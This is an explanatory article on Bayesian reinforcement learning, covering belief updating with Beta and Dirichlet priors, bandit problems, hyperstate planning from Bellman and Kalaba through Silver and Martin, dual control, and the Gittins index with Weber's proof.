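# Bayesian reinforcement learning: planning over beliefs about an unknown environment

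## The problem of acting while still learning

Bayesian reinforcement learning is an approach to making decisions in an environment whose workings are partly unknown. In reinforcement learning, an agent (such as a program, a robot or a doctor running a trial) acts step by step, observes what happens and tries to collect as much total reward as possible. A Bayesian agent also keeps an explicit probability distribution over how the environment might work and updates it after every step. In the full version of the idea, the agent chooses each action both for its reward and for what the agent will learn from it. The idea dates from the 1950s. In principle, it determines how much an agent should experiment, but the calculation is difficult, and most of the field's history is about how to carry it out.

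### Markov decision processes

The usual model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward r(s, a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) uses an online shop as its running example. The state describes the customer, including the contents of the cart, and the action is the product the shop suggests next. The customer then adds something to the cart, keeps browsing or checks out, and the reward is the profit at checkout.

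A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Comparing two policies requires a way to total rewards that arrive at different times. If a fixed number of steps remains (the horizon), simple addition works. If the process has no end, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 keeps the total finite by multiplying each reward by γ for every step of delay. If rewards are at most R per step, the total is at most R/(1 − γ), which is 20R when γ = 0.95. Berry (1976), in *The Application of Two-Armed Bandit Strategies to Clinical Trials*, points out that 1/(1 − γ) corresponds roughly to the number of patients in a trial, and that discounting resembles a trial with a constant chance 1 − γ of ending after each patient.

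The value function of a policy gives the expected total reward from each state onward. The best achievable value, V(s), satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ], where the sum is over next states s′.

In words, the value of a state is the reward of the best action now plus the discounted average value of wherever that action leads. With a fixed horizon, one solves the equation backward, starting from a value of zero when no steps remain and computing the values with one step left, then two, and so on. Without a horizon, value iteration starts from any guess for V and applies the right-hand side repeatedly until the values converge. Both methods need the probabilities P, so they suit a shop that already knows how customers respond and only has to plan.

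### Beliefs about unknown probabilities

When P is unknown, the agent starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of P, and revises it by Bayes' rule. The revised distribution, the posterior, is proportional to the prior times the probability of the data under each possible value of P.

The simplest case has a single unknown probability θ, such as the chance that a treatment works. A convenient prior is the Beta distribution, Beta(α, β), whose density is proportional to θ^(α−1) (1−θ)^(β−1) and whose mean is α/(α + β). A success multiplies the density by θ, giving Beta(α + 1, β), and a failure multiplies it by 1 − θ, giving Beta(α, β + 1), so the agent learns by counting successes and failures. Jacko (2019), in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, describes the starting values of α and β as pseudo-observations, meaning successes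 and failures that the agent acts as if it had seen before the start. The uniform prior, which treats every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely, is Beta(1, 1).

Separate counts of wins and losses contain more information than an average. *Exploration and Exploitation* (2022), a textbook chapter, compares a slot machine that has 1 win and no losses with another that has 4 wins and 1 loss. From a uniform prior, the posteriors are Beta(2, 1) and Beta(5, 2), with means of 2/3 and 5/7. The second machine looks slightly better, but the agent knows much less about the first. The first posterior has a standard deviation of 0.24, compared with 0.16 for the second, and one more play on the first machine would change the agent's belief more.

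When there are more than two possible outcomes, the Dirichlet distribution replaces the Beta. It has one count for each outcome, and each observation adds one to the observed outcome's count. The mean probability of an outcome is its count divided by the sum of the counts. For an MDP, the usual choice is a separate Dirichlet distribution for each pair of state and action, which assumes that experience with one pair gives no information about the others. Even a toy environment with five states and two actions then needs 50 counts, one for each of the five possible next states in each of the ten pairs.

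A related model, the partially observable MDP (POMDP), covers environments in which the agent cannot see the whole state. Each step yields an observation that depends on the hidden state, and the agent acts on a belief, a probability distribution over possible states. To update its belief, the agent first applies the transition probabilities to the old belief, then reweights each state by how likely the observation is in that state. Suppose the shop's belief gives a 30% chance that a visitor means to buy, and that such visitors open a product's page 80% of the time while others do so 20% of the time. If the visitor opens the page, the probability that they mean to buy rises to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%.

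An MDP with unknown probabilities can be treated as a partially observable MDP. The hidden part of the state is θ, the unknown probabilities, which never change, and the belief is the posterior over θ. The visible state and this belief together form a hyperstate, which work in the 1950s and 1960s used to turn learning into a planning problem.

### Exploring, exploiting and regret

An agent that gathers its own data faces a conflict that a statistician with a finished data set does not. According to *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021), an agent that sees only a small part of its environment will decide badly for lack of knowledge, while one that concentrates on unfamiliar parts gives up immediate reward. The first agent is exploiting and the second is exploring. In Berry's clinical version, an early patient should get the treatment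 that looks better but should also get the one about which there is more to learn, and these are sometimes different treatments.

Bandit problems isolate this conflict. They are MDPs with a single state, in which each action ("arm", after the slot machine) gives a random reward drawn from its own fixed distribution. Jacko credits William Thompson, a biostatistician at Yale, with first stating the two-armed problem in 1933. Herbert Robbins posed it again in 1952, without a prior and apparently without knowing of Thompson's work.

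The usual measure of failure is regret, the difference between the reward the best arm would have given and the reward the agent received. Frequentist regret is its average for a fixed θ, and Bayesian regret also averages over the prior on θ. With two arms and independent uniform priors on their success rates, the better arm succeeds 2/3 of the time on average. Assigning every patient by coin flip succeeds 1/2 of the time, so its Bayesian regret is one success for every six patients. The prior alone determines the best arm's expected reward, so the policy that maximizes expected reward under the prior also minimizes Bayesian regret.

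Regret usually cannot fall to zero, but it can be small. Berry considers 100 patients and two treatments, one that works 75% of the time and one that works 25% of the time, with each equally likely to be the better one. The best procedure gives each patient the treatment with the larger surplus of successes over failures so far. Its expected success rate is 74.0%, compared with 75% if the better treatment were known from the start. Experimenting on the first 14 patients and then committing to one treatment achieves 72.6%.

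### A sure action and an unknown one

A small example shows how a Bayesian agent resolves the conflict. One action gives a fixed reward p at every step. The other gives a reward of 1 with probability θ and 0 otherwise, and the agent has a uniform prior on θ. This is called a "one-armed bandit", although, as Lattimore and Szepesvári note in *Bandit Algorithms*, it is a two-armed bandit in which one arm's reward is known. For now, rewards are not discounted.

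With one step left, the agent can't use anything it learns from trying the unknown action, which has an expected reward of 1/2. It should therefore try that action only if the known action's expected reward, p, is below 1/2.

**Two steps left.** Trying the unknown action first earns 1/2 on average and leaves the agent better informed. Half the time it sees a success, the belief becomes Beta(2, 1), and the action now has a mean of 2/3. Half the time it sees a failure, and the mean drops to 1/3. For any p between those two numbers, the agent repeats the action after a success and takes the sure payment after a failure. The total is

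1/2 + (1/2)(2/3) + (1/2)p = 5/6 + p/2.

The agent learns nothing by taking the sure payment first, so if p is above 1/2 it will take the payment again, for a total of 2p. The expected total from trying the unknown option first is 5/6 + p/2, which is higher than 2p when p is below 5/9, or about 0.556.

When the sure action yields p = 0.55 per step, trying the unknown action first gives an expected total reward of 1.108 over two steps, compared with 1.100 for taking the sure action both times. The try loses 0.05 in expected reward at the first step but gains 0.058 at the second, because half the time the agent can then expect 0.667 instead of 0.55. If the discount factor γ is below 6/7, the later gain no longer makes up for the earlier loss.

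**Three steps left.** Suppose p lies between 1/2 and 0.7. After a first success, two steps remain with belief Beta(2, 1). Another try has a mean of 2/3. A second success raises the mean to 3/4, so the agent continues; a failure lowers it to 1/2, so the agent switches. These two steps are worth 2/3 + (2/3)(3/4) + (1/3)p = 7/6 + p/3. After a first failure the agent does best to take the sure payment twice, for 2p. Trying first is therefore worth

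1/2 + (1/2)(7/6 + p/3) + (1/2)(2p) = 13/12 + 7p/6.

Setting this equal to 3p gives p = 13/22, about 0.591. With four steps left the same calculation gives 77/125, or 0.616.

The comparison with 3p assumes that an agent which starts with the sure action stays with it. At the break-even point that is correct, and it reflects a general result. Berry and Fristedt (1979), in *Bernoulli One-Armed Bandits*, proved that for a broad class of ways of weighting future payoffs, including a fixed horizon and ordinary discounting, a pull of the known arm should always be followed by another. The known arm leaves the belief where it was while the time in which to use new knowledge runs down. So if W(n, α, β) stands for the best total with n steps left and belief Beta(α, β), and m = α/(α + β), the whole problem reduces to one recursion:

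W(n, α, β) = max{ np, m + m W(n−1, α+1, β) + (1−m) W(n−1, α, β+1) }.

The break-even payments 1/2, 5/9, 13/22 are finite-horizon versions of the Gittins index, which scores each arm separately. *Computing a Classic Index for Finite-Horizon Bandits* describes the finite-horizon index as the highest achievable ratio of expected reward to expected time spent playing. The payments rise with the horizon because there are more steps left in which to use what is learned from each pull. Berry concludes that, given enough patients, it can be optimal to continue with an experimental treatment through an arbitrarily long run of failures, as long as the prior leaves some chance that it beats the standard one.

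### Having a belief, acting on its mean, planning to learn

Descriptions of Bayesian agents often conflate three things. The first is having a belief. An agent can update its posterior perfectly and still choose actions by tossing a coin, so its belief has no influence on what it explores.

The next approach is to act on the belief's mean. The agent replaces every unknown probability with its current average, solves the resulting MDP (the mean model) as if it were the truth, takes a step, updates the belief and solves again. *EUBRL* (2025), a paper on Bayesian exploration, says this shortcut "fixes the belief during planning". The belief changes between plans, but the agent ignores future changes when it plans, so it assigns no value to finding anything out.

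At p = 0.55, one action in the mean model has an expected reward of 0.55 and the other 0.5. The agent takes the first and learns nothing from it, so it faces the same comparison at every step and never tries the unknown action, however many steps remain. An agent that knew θ would take the sure action when θ is below 0.55 and the unknown action when θ is above it, averaging 0.651 per step over the prior. The stuck agent therefore loses about 0.101 per step on average. At p = 0.45, the same agent does try the unknown action, but only because its mean reward of 0.5 happens to exceed 0.45. It will sensibly switch to the sure action after a failure. The plan still underestimates the agent's reward, because the mean model predicts 1.00 over two steps and the agent will average 1.058.

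The full Bayesian method plans over the ways the belief may change. The look-aheads above did this by splitting the future into a branch with mean 2/3 and a branch with mean 1/3 and letting the agent choose differently in each. Of the three methods, only this one accounts for the value of information, and it does so without a separate curiosity bonus. That value comes entirely from the later choices that the information would change.

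Planning to learn helps when actions differ in what they reveal, but it is not always necessary. In Berry's trial, one treatment succeeds 75% of the time and the other 25%, and the doctor does not know which is which. A failure of one treatment is as informative as a success of the other, so the doctor learns the same amount from either. The best procedure is therefore to give each patient the treatment that currently seems more likely to work, as if no other patients would follow.

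### What "optimal" means here

A policy is Bayes-optimal if it maximises expected total reward over states and beliefs together. As Ghavamzadeh and colleagues note, such a policy generally collects less reward than the best policy for an agent that already knows the environment, because it may have to use some actions to learn about the environment. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a racing driver on an unfamiliar track, whose best strategy is to drive and brake a few times to learn how slippery it is, even though this makes the first run slower.

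The Bayes-optimal choice maximizes expected reward under the agent's own prior, so it can be worse than another choice in the actual environment. With two steps left and p = 0.55, trying first earns, on average for a given θ, (θ − 0.55)(θ + 1) more than taking the sure payment twice. This difference is positive only when θ exceeds 0.55, which has a probability of 45% under the uniform prior, so the Bayes-optimal choice is more likely than not to be the worse one. It still has the higher expected reward under the prior because the gains when θ is high are larger than the losses when θ is low. For example, trying first gains 0.665 if θ is 0.9 and loses 0.42 if θ is 0.2.

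A different prior can reverse the choice in the same environment. Suppose the agent starts from Beta(1, 3), as if it had begun with the uniform prior and seen two failures. The unknown action then has a mean of 1/4, and a success would raise it only to 2/5, still below the sure payment of 0.55. No result of the first try could change the second action, so over two steps the information is worth nothing and the agent takes the sure payment twice. If θ is in fact 0.9, the agent collects 1.10, while taking the unknown action twice would have earned 1.80 on average. Its choice is still Bayes-optimal because the theory takes the prior as given.

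## 1956 to 1967: knowledge becomes part of the state

In the one-armed bandit, the function W(n, α, β) takes as inputs the number of steps left and the agent's counts of successes and failures. Richard Bellman, who developed dynamic programming (solving a decision problem backward from its last step), extended this idea to a much wider class of problems. According to *A comparison study of optimal and suboptimal intervention policies*, an article on controlling gene networks, he started with a two-armed bandit with discounted costs and later used the term "adaptive control" for processes whose transition probabilities are not fully known. The bandit paper appeared in 1956, and Bellman and Kalaba set out the general method in *Dynamic Programming and Adaptive Processes* (1959).

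### The information pattern

Bellman and Kalaba classify decision problems by how much the decision-maker knows. In a deterministic process, each decision has one known result. In a stochastic process, the results are random but their probabilities are known. In an adaptive process, the probabilities are fixed but unknown, and the decision-maker can learn about them along the way.

To handle the adaptive case, they redefine the state as the system's physical state together with an "information pattern", the decision-maker's current probability distribution for the outcomes of decisions. They assume a starting distribution and a rule for revising it. After each decision, the decision-maker observes the new physical state and uses the rule to revise the distribution. Since the rule is known from the start, the decision-maker can work out in advance what it would believe after every possible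 outcome. This turns the problem with unknown probabilities into one with known probabilities and a larger state, so dynamic programming applies.

The value function now takes a whole probability distribution as an input, and no computer can store a table covering all possible distributions. Bellman and Kalaba therefore assume a family of distributions, each described by a few numbers, in which revising one distribution always gives another in the same family. Learning then only changes those numbers. The Beta distributions are one such family, and Bellman and Kalaba point out their analytical advantages.

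In their worked example, a controller must keep a quantity u near zero. At each step u changes to au + r + v, where a is a known constant, v is the controller's correction (up to some maximum size), and r is a random push, equal to 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The goal is to minimize the final distance from zero plus a penalty for each squared deviation along the way. If p is known, the controller can choose its correction from u and the number of steps left. If p is unknown, it also needs m, the number of pushes so far, and n, the number of steps without one. With a uniform prior on p, the probability of a push at the next step is (m + 1)/(m + n + 2), so three pushes in four steps give 2/3.

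In this example the controller gains nothing by experimenting. Whatever correction it makes, it gets exactly one observation of the push, because it can work out whether a push occurred from that correction and the values of u before and after the step. These observations affect its later decisions. The general recurrence also covers problems in which the controller's decisions affect what it learns.

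### Dual control

Alexander Feldbaum, a control engineer in Moscow, worked on that harder case. In *Dual control theory. I* (1960), he compared basic problems of communication theory with those of automatic control, introduced the idea of dual control, and formulated the problem of designing a statistically optimal dual controller. He left the solution and examples to three further papers. He also ran a laboratory for "search and self-adjusting systems", according to *Alexander A. Feldbaum*, a biographical page from his institute.

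"Dual" refers to the two effects of a control action, on the system and on what the controller can infer about it. Suppose that the next deviation is u + θv plus noise, where θ is the system's unknown response to a correction v, and that the belief about θ has mean 1 and variance 1. A controller that treated θ as exactly 1 would choose v = −u. But the expected squared deviation, leaving out the noise, is (u + v)² + v², which falls from u² at v = −u to its minimum of u²/2 at v = −u/2. Engineers use the term "caution" for the principle that a controller should act less strongly when it is unsure of its own effect.

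Caution also slows learning. If the belief about θ is a normal distribution and the noise has variance 1, a correction v reduces the variance of the belief from 1 to 1/(1 + v²). When u = 2, the full correction leaves a variance of 0.2 and the cautious one leaves 0.5. When u = 0, a controller that considers only the next step makes no correction, so it learns nothing about θ. If many steps remain, a controller may do better to disturb the system on purpose, which engineers call probing, and use what it learns to improve later corrections.

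Bellman and Kalaba proposed planning over the system's state and the controller's belief together, which lets an optimal controller balance caution with probing. For most systems, nobody could solve the resulting equations numerically. In model-based Bayesian reinforcement learning, the agent keeps a belief about the transition probabilities. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues trace this approach to the work on dual control.

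### The Bellman equation over hyperstates

For an MDP with a finite number of states and actions, Dirichlet counts make the method concrete. Let φ be the full table of counts, where φ(s, a, s′) counts moves from state s to state s′ under action a and includes the prior's pseudo-observations. The hyperstate is the pair (s, φ). If the rewards are known, its value satisfies

V(s, φ) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ (φ(s, a, s′) / N(s, a)) V(s′, φ′) ],

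where the sum is over next states s′, N(s, a) is the total of the counts for state s and action a, and φ′ is the table φ with one added to φ(s, a, s′).

The reward r(s, a) depends only on the physical state and the action, so the agent receives no reward directly for learning. The fraction φ(s, a, s′)/N(s, a) is the mean of the unknown probability under the current belief. For a single step, the agent needs only this mean. If its belief about a probability averages 2/3, it should expect that outcome with probability 2/3, however uncertain it is about the true value. The last factor, V(s′, φ′), is the value of continuing from the new state with the new counts φ′, which are determined once s′ is known.

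The equation differs from the ordinary Bellman equation for the mean model only in using V(s′, φ′) instead of V(s′, φ). The whole value of exploration therefore comes from the update from φ to φ′, which adds one to a count.

Duff and Barto (1996), in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, illustrate the equation with two states and two actions. Each action either leaves the process in its current state or moves it to the other one, so four Beta distributions describe the belief, one for each pair of state and action. Suppose all four are uniform and the agent takes action 1 in state 1. The process stays there with probability 1/2. If it stays, the counts for that pair become (2, 1), and the probability of staying the next time rises to 2/3. If it moves to state 2, the counts become (1, 2), but the probability of staying in state 2 is still 1/2 under either action, because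 the agent has tried neither there. Each step raises the total count by one, so the agent never returns to an earlier hyperstate, even when it returns to an earlier state.

Duff and Barto credit Bellman and Kalaba with solving the conflict between exploring and exploiting "in principle", for anyone who accepts a prior. Duff later named the enlarged problem the Bayes-adaptive MDP. Van Hee (1978), in a monograph on controlling Markov chains with unknown transition laws, says that in 1970 Hinderer gave the first systematic proof that the enlarged problem is equivalent to the original, for countable sets of states and actions, and that Rieder then extended the proof to more general spaces.

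### Silver's mouse game

Edward Silver, a doctoral student of Ronald Howard at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), worked out what such a calculation involves. *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards* (Silver, 1963) begins with a simple kind of uncertainty, in which the agent has a list of fully specified transition matrices, one of which governs the process, and a probability for each.

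In his example, Bob has two white mice that look the same. He puts one in a pair of connected cages, and Ray, who knows the habits of both mice, has to say which one it is. In each time period, mouse 1 crosses from cage 1 to cage 2 with probability 0.9 and from cage 2 to cage 1 with probability 0.7. For mouse 2, these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.4.

Watching the mouse changes Ray's belief through Bayes' rule. Suppose he starts with a probability of 0.8 for mouse 1 and then sees it stay in cage 1 twice, cross to cage 2 twice and cross back twice. A sequence with these counts has a probability of 0.00397 for mouse 1 and 0.01 for mouse 2, so the probability of mouse 1 falls to 0.61. (Silver prints 0.137, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.)

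Ray pays 5 if he names mouse 1 when it is mouse 2, and 16 if he names mouse 2 when it is mouse 1. Before answering, he may pay to watch the next period. When the mouse starts that period in cage 1, watching costs 0.5 if it stays and 1 if it crosses. When it starts in cage 2, watching costs nothing if it stays and 0.3 if it crosses.

Let a be Ray's probability that it is mouse 1. If he has to answer at once, naming mouse 1 has an expected cost of 5(1 − a) and naming mouse 2 has an expected cost of 16a, so he should name mouse 1 if a is above 5/21, or about 0.238. The threshold is far below 1/2 because wrongly naming mouse 2 has a cost of 16, compared with 5 for wrongly naming mouse 1.

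**One look left.** Suppose the mouse is in cage 1. Mouse 1 is more likely to cross, so a natural plan is to look once, name mouse 1 if the mouse crosses and name mouse 2 if it stays. If it really is mouse 1, the look costs 0.95 on average, and there is a 10% chance of an error costing 16, for a total of 2.55. If it is mouse 2, the look costs 0.75 and there is a 50% chance of an error costing 5, for a total of 3.25. The expected cost is therefore

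2.55a + 3.25(1 − a) = 3.25 − 0.70a.

This is lower than the cost of naming either mouse at once when a is between 0.194 and 0.407. Below that range Ray should name mouse 2, and above it mouse 1, because he is already sure enough that looking isn't worth it.

Silver repeats the calculation with two and three looks left. For a mouse in cage 1 and a = 0.3, the lowest expected costs are as follows.

| Looks available | Expected cost |
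|---|---|
| 0 | 3.50 |
| 1 | 3.04 |
| 2 | 3.04 |
| 3 | 2.94 |

(Silver gives the last figure as 3.00, but his formulas yield 2.94.) The option of a second look is worth nothing, but the option of a third is worth 0.10. If the mouse crosses during the first look, the probability that it is mouse 1 rises to 0.435. With one look left in cage 2, watching is worthwhile only if that probability is below 0.365, so Ray should stop. With two looks left, watching is worthwhile up to 0.483, so he should continue. A rule that allowed another look only when that look was worthwhile on its own would miss this gain.

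### Why the cost is piecewise linear

The one-look plan has a fixed average cost for each mouse, and *a* only determines how to weight the two, so the plan's cost is a straight line in *a*. Silver proved that the lowest achievable cost consists of straight pieces like this for any number of candidate matrices, states and looks.

The proof is by induction on the number of looks left. With no looks left, the expected cost of naming a particular matrix is a sum of known costs weighted by the agent's probabilities. Each expected cost is therefore linear in the belief, and the lowest of several linear functions is piecewise linear.

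Suppose the result holds with one look fewer. Bayes' rule is not linear, but its denominator cancels when Ray calculates an expected cost. If the mouse stays in cage 1, for example, the new probability of mouse 1 is 0.1a/(0.5 − 0.4a), where the denominator is the probability that the mouse stays. Naming mouse 2 then costs 16 × 0.1a/(0.5 − 0.4a). Ray multiplies the cost after each observation by the probability of that observation, so this cost becomes 1.6a. The same cancellation happens for every possible observation, so the expected cost of looking is piecewise linear, and so is the lower of that cost and the cost of stopping.

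This makes an exact solution possible even though *a* can take infinitely many values. With two looks left in cage 2, five straight pieces describe the optimal cost for every belief. The lines in Silver's proof require a finite list of candidates. When the unknown probabilities can take any value, a theorem from 2006 gives a corresponding result with polynomials in place of lines.

Silver also noted that the number of candidate matrices, rather than the number of states, determines whether the calculation is feasible. An extra state adds only one value to the current-state variable, while an extra matrix adds a dimension to the belief. If a computer stores beliefs in steps of one percentage point, there are 101 possible beliefs with two matrices, 5,151 with three and about 4 × 10¹² with ten. A short list of matrices keeps the calculation small, but if the true matrix is not on the list, the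 agent can never learn this.

### Counts instead of a list

Silver considered it more natural to place a distribution directly on the transition probabilities. He gave each row of the transition matrix its own Dirichlet distribution, which he called the multidimensional Beta. He showed that updating on observed transitions only requires adding to the distributions' counts.

Silver also gave a method for turning an expert's judgment into prior counts. In his example, the expert expects four outcomes to have probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and gives a variance for each. The best fit has counts of 5, 9, 14 and 19, as if the expert had already seen 47 cases. The expert is much surer of the third probability than of the second, with variances of 0.001 and 0.008, but the fitted distribution reverses this, with variances of 0.0044 and 0.0032. Once the means of a Dirichlet distribution are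 fixed, only the total count can be adjusted, so the distribution generally can't match a separate variance for each probability. Silver looked for a more flexible distribution that would still be easy to update and did not find one.

He was also dissatisfied with treating the rows as independent. He wrote that in many applications, experience with one row gives information about another, and in the extreme case two rows are identical, though their values are unknown. Later researchers call the assumption that rows are identical parameter tying, and use it to reduce the number of probabilities an agent has to learn.

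Silver's decision problems are limited because the agent only watches, possibly for a price, and then decides once. Ray can pay to see the mouse move, but he can't influence where it goes. Similarly, a vendor offered the chance to run a stand at five hockey games can only gather information and then accept or refuse. His expected revenue is $156.40 per game and his costs are $161, so he would decline. A friend offers to sell him the result and revenue from one earlier game. Silver calculates that this information is worth up to $9.25, since a high enough revenue would change the vendor's mind.

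In the full control problem, the agent chooses an action at every step, and its choices affect both where it goes next and what it learns. Silver thought analyzing this problem would be "quite formidable". He listed it among the topics for further research, along with the case in which an agent changes its strategy while already using the process.

Two years later, Cozzolino, Gonzalez-Zubieta and Miller, also at MIT, proposed acting on the mean model as a shortcut. Duff and Barto report that the three warned that an agent using it might never discover that a policy that looked bad at the start was very good.

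### Martin's book

Martin's *Bayesian Decision Problems and Markov Chains* (1967), based on a 1965 MIT thesis, brought this research together. In *Bayesian Decision Theory Applied to the Finite State Markov Decision Problem*, Osgood (1972) credits Martin with showing that a "matrix beta" prior over a whole transition matrix remains matrix beta after any observed transitions. Bellman and Kalaba had needed a family of distributions that beliefs would stay within as they were updated, and Martin's result provided one for all the transition probabilities of an MDP at once.

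Martin also studied how to solve the enlarged problem by successive approximation, another name for value iteration. Van Hee reports that even Martin's examples with two states and two actions took a lot of computing time.

Osgood was harsher, complaining that the MIT work, as Martin summarized it, included no way to specify a decision. This is hard to reconcile with van Hee's account, because a solution to the enlarged problem specifies an action for every hyperstate. Osgood probably had a different problem in mind, in which the decision-maker observes until satisfied and then chooses once among several decisions, each with its own transition matrix and rewards. The decision-maker can make that choice by comparing the expected long-run reward of each decision under the current belief, without planning over future beliefs.

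Researchers were also starting to combine the engineering and statistical approaches. In a thesis at Imperial College London, Riordon (1967) developed a theory of "dual strategies" for Markov processes that included a Bayesian treatment.

### The expanding grid

Martin's small examples took so long because the number of hyperstates increases with every step the agent looks ahead. Duff and Barto credit Bellman with naming this the "problem of the expanding grid." The rate of growth depends on what one counts.

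In the process with two states and two actions, each step has four possibilities, since the agent takes one of two actions and then sees one of two next states. After 20 steps there are 4²⁰ possible histories, or about 10¹². But the order of events does not matter to the agent's belief. Staying in state 1 once under each action gives the same counts whichever action came first. There are eight counters, one for each combination of state, action and next state, and 20 observations to distribute among them. This can be done in

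C(27, 7) = 888,030

ways, so there are at most 888,030 distinct count vectors. Not all of them can occur, because the process can't leave state 1 twice without returning in between. From a fixed starting state, 128,094 are possible. Since the starting state and the counts also determine the current state, this is the exact number of hyperstates after 20 steps.

Duff and Barto write that the number of hyperstates grows exponentially with the horizon, and Ghavamzadeh and colleagues give |S|^t reachable states after t steps, where |S| is the number of physical states. Both statements are correct for histories, but those with the same counts and the same current state share a hyperstate, so a program that merges them calculates each value only once. With d counters, the number of count vectors after n steps is C(n + d − 1, d − 1), which for large n grows like n^(d−1). The two-state example has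 eight counters, so the number grows like the seventh power of the horizon. Going from 20 to 40 steps multiplies the bound on count vectors by about 71, to 63 million, and the number of histories by 10¹².

Polynomial growth can still be too fast. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.95, so the total discounted reward is at most 20. The agent must look 59 steps ahead to be sure that rewards beyond the planning horizon add less than 1 to that total. With eight counters, the bound for the last step alone is about 780 million count vectors.

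The exponent also increases with the number of unknown probabilities. An MDP with S states and A actions has S²A counters if every state can follow every other, so the exponent is S²A − 1. The toy environment with five states and two actions has 50 counters, so its exponent is 49. After 20 steps it has 10²⁰ histories and up to about 10¹⁷ count vectors, so merging histories no longer makes the problem tractable.

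## 1974 to 2002: bandits solved exactly, the general problem found hard

In 1974 John Gittins and David Jones published an exact solution to the multi-armed bandit with discounted rewards and no final step, a learning problem with far too many hyperstates to list. At each step the agent plays one arm, which gives a reward and changes state, while the other arms' states stay the same. In the Bayesian version, an arm's state is the agent's belief about it. If the arm can only succeed or fail, that belief is a pair of Beta counts.

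*Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (2015) explains that the result matters because it splits a problem with many arms into separate problems with one arm each. With five arms, 50 plays can lead to about 12.6 billion sets of counts. A single arm can reach only 1,326 pairs of counts in 50 plays or fewer, and one table of values for those pairs works for any number of arms.

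### The Gittins index

The table gives each arm a number that depends only on that arm's own state, and the agent plays the arm with the highest number. This number, the Gittins index, is the best ratio of expected discounted reward to expected discounted time:

G = max over τ of E[r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(τ−1) r_(τ−1)] / E[1 + γ + … + γ^(τ−1)].

Here τ is the number of plays under a stopping rule, which determines after each play whether the agent quits, based on the results so far. The agent must play at least once.

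For an arm with a uniform prior and a discount factor of 0.95, playing once and quitting gives a ratio of expected discounted reward to expected discounted time of 1/2. Playing until the first failure gives a higher ratio. The chance that the first t plays all succeed is 1/(t + 1), so the expected discounted time is the sum of 0.95^t/(t + 1) over t ≥ 0, or 3.153. The expected discounted reward is 2.267, so the ratio is 0.719. Under the best rule, the agent also keeps playing after a failure if it follows a long enough run of successes, which raises the ratio to 0.761. This is the arm's index, and it is well above the mean of 1/2 because the agent plays for a long time if the arm is good and quits early if it is bad.

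The ratio is at least λ exactly when the expected discounted total of reward minus λ is at least zero, so the index is also a price per play. *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit* (2026) defines it as the charge at which a player who may withdraw at any time is indifferent between playing and withdrawing. Equivalently, it is the sure wage at which an agent is indifferent between taking the wage forever and trying the arm first, with the wage still available later. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, reduce the theory to this comparison of each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one.

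The wage can be higher than the arm's mean even after many plays. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) uses indices to check a tree-search program, and gives the example of an arm with belief Beta(17, 19) and a discount factor of 0.95. The arm's mean is 17/36, or 0.472, but its index is 0.5044, so an agent should choose it over a sure 0.5 per step. The paper gives the totals as 0.5044/(1 − 0.95) = 10.088 for playing the arm first and 0.5 + 0.95 × 10.088 = 10.0836 for taking the sure payment first. The true margin is smaller than this difference of 0.0044, because the arm is worth 10.088 only to an agent whose fallback pays 0.5044 per step, not 0.5.

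In the range of counts that Guez and colleagues examined, the index exceeds 0.5 when β is at most α + 1, and also when β = α + 2 and α is at least 6. An agent that considered only the mean would reject all of these arms with β greater than α.

An index also differs from the gain an agent expects from its next step. Scully and Terenin illustrate this with the economist Martin Weitzman's "Pandora's box" problem, which has no discounting. An agent has an open box containing 10 and two closed boxes that cost 1 each to open. Box 1 contains 14 with probability 1/2, box 2 contains 18 with probability 1/5, and each is otherwise empty. The agent may open both but can keep only one prize. If it could open only one box, it should choose box 1, which gives an expected result of 11, compared with 10.6 for box 2. Because it can open the other box if the one it chooses is empty, it should start with box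 2, which gives 11.4, compared with 11.3 for starting with box 1.

The indices give this order directly. A closed box's index is the prize in hand, g, at which opening the box would just break even. For box 1, (14 − g)/2 = 1, so g = 12. For box 2, (18 − g)/5 = 1, so g = 13.

### Why playing the highest index is optimal

The mathematician Richard Weber gave a short proof in which a casino charges a fee for each play. The casino first sets each arm's fee equal to its index, so a gambler who plays that arm and quits at the best moment breaks even on average. The casino never raises a fee, but if an arm's index drops below its fee, the casino cuts the fee to the new index, which makes further play fair again.

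Under these fees, no way of playing a single arm makes a profit on average. Switching between arms doesn't help, because an arm doesn't change while it isn't being played. A break only multiplies the arm's later profits and losses by a power of γ. On average, this has the same effect as quitting the arm with some probability, and no rule for quitting makes a profit on average. So under any strategy, the expected discounted rewards are at most the expected discounted fees.

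Now suppose the gambler always plays the arm with the highest fee. As long as the arm's index stays above its fee, the fee does not change and the gambler keeps playing. The gambler leaves an arm only after the casino has cut its fee, and has broken even on it, on average, at that point, so the gambler's expected rewards equal the expected fees.

This gambler also pays the largest possible discounted total of fees. Each arm has its own sequence of fees, which never increases and does not depend on when the gambler plays the arm. Suppose one arm's fees are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and another's are 0.7, 0.65 and 0.3. Earlier payments count more, so the total is largest when the gambler pays the fees in descending order: 0.8, 0.7, 0.65, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3. Choosing the highest fee each time produces this order. The gambler's rewards therefore equal the largest total of fees that any strategy could pay.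 Since no strategy can earn more than its fees, none can earn more than this gambler does.

The arm with the highest fee also has the highest index, because the index of the arm in play is at least its fee and the index of every other arm equals its fee. Choosing the arm with the highest index is therefore optimal. In Scully and Terenin's statement of the theorem, a policy is optimal if and only if it always chooses an arm with the highest index. *Gittins' theorem under uncertainty* (2019) proves a robust version for losses using similar ideas, a running extreme of the index and the effect of delay.

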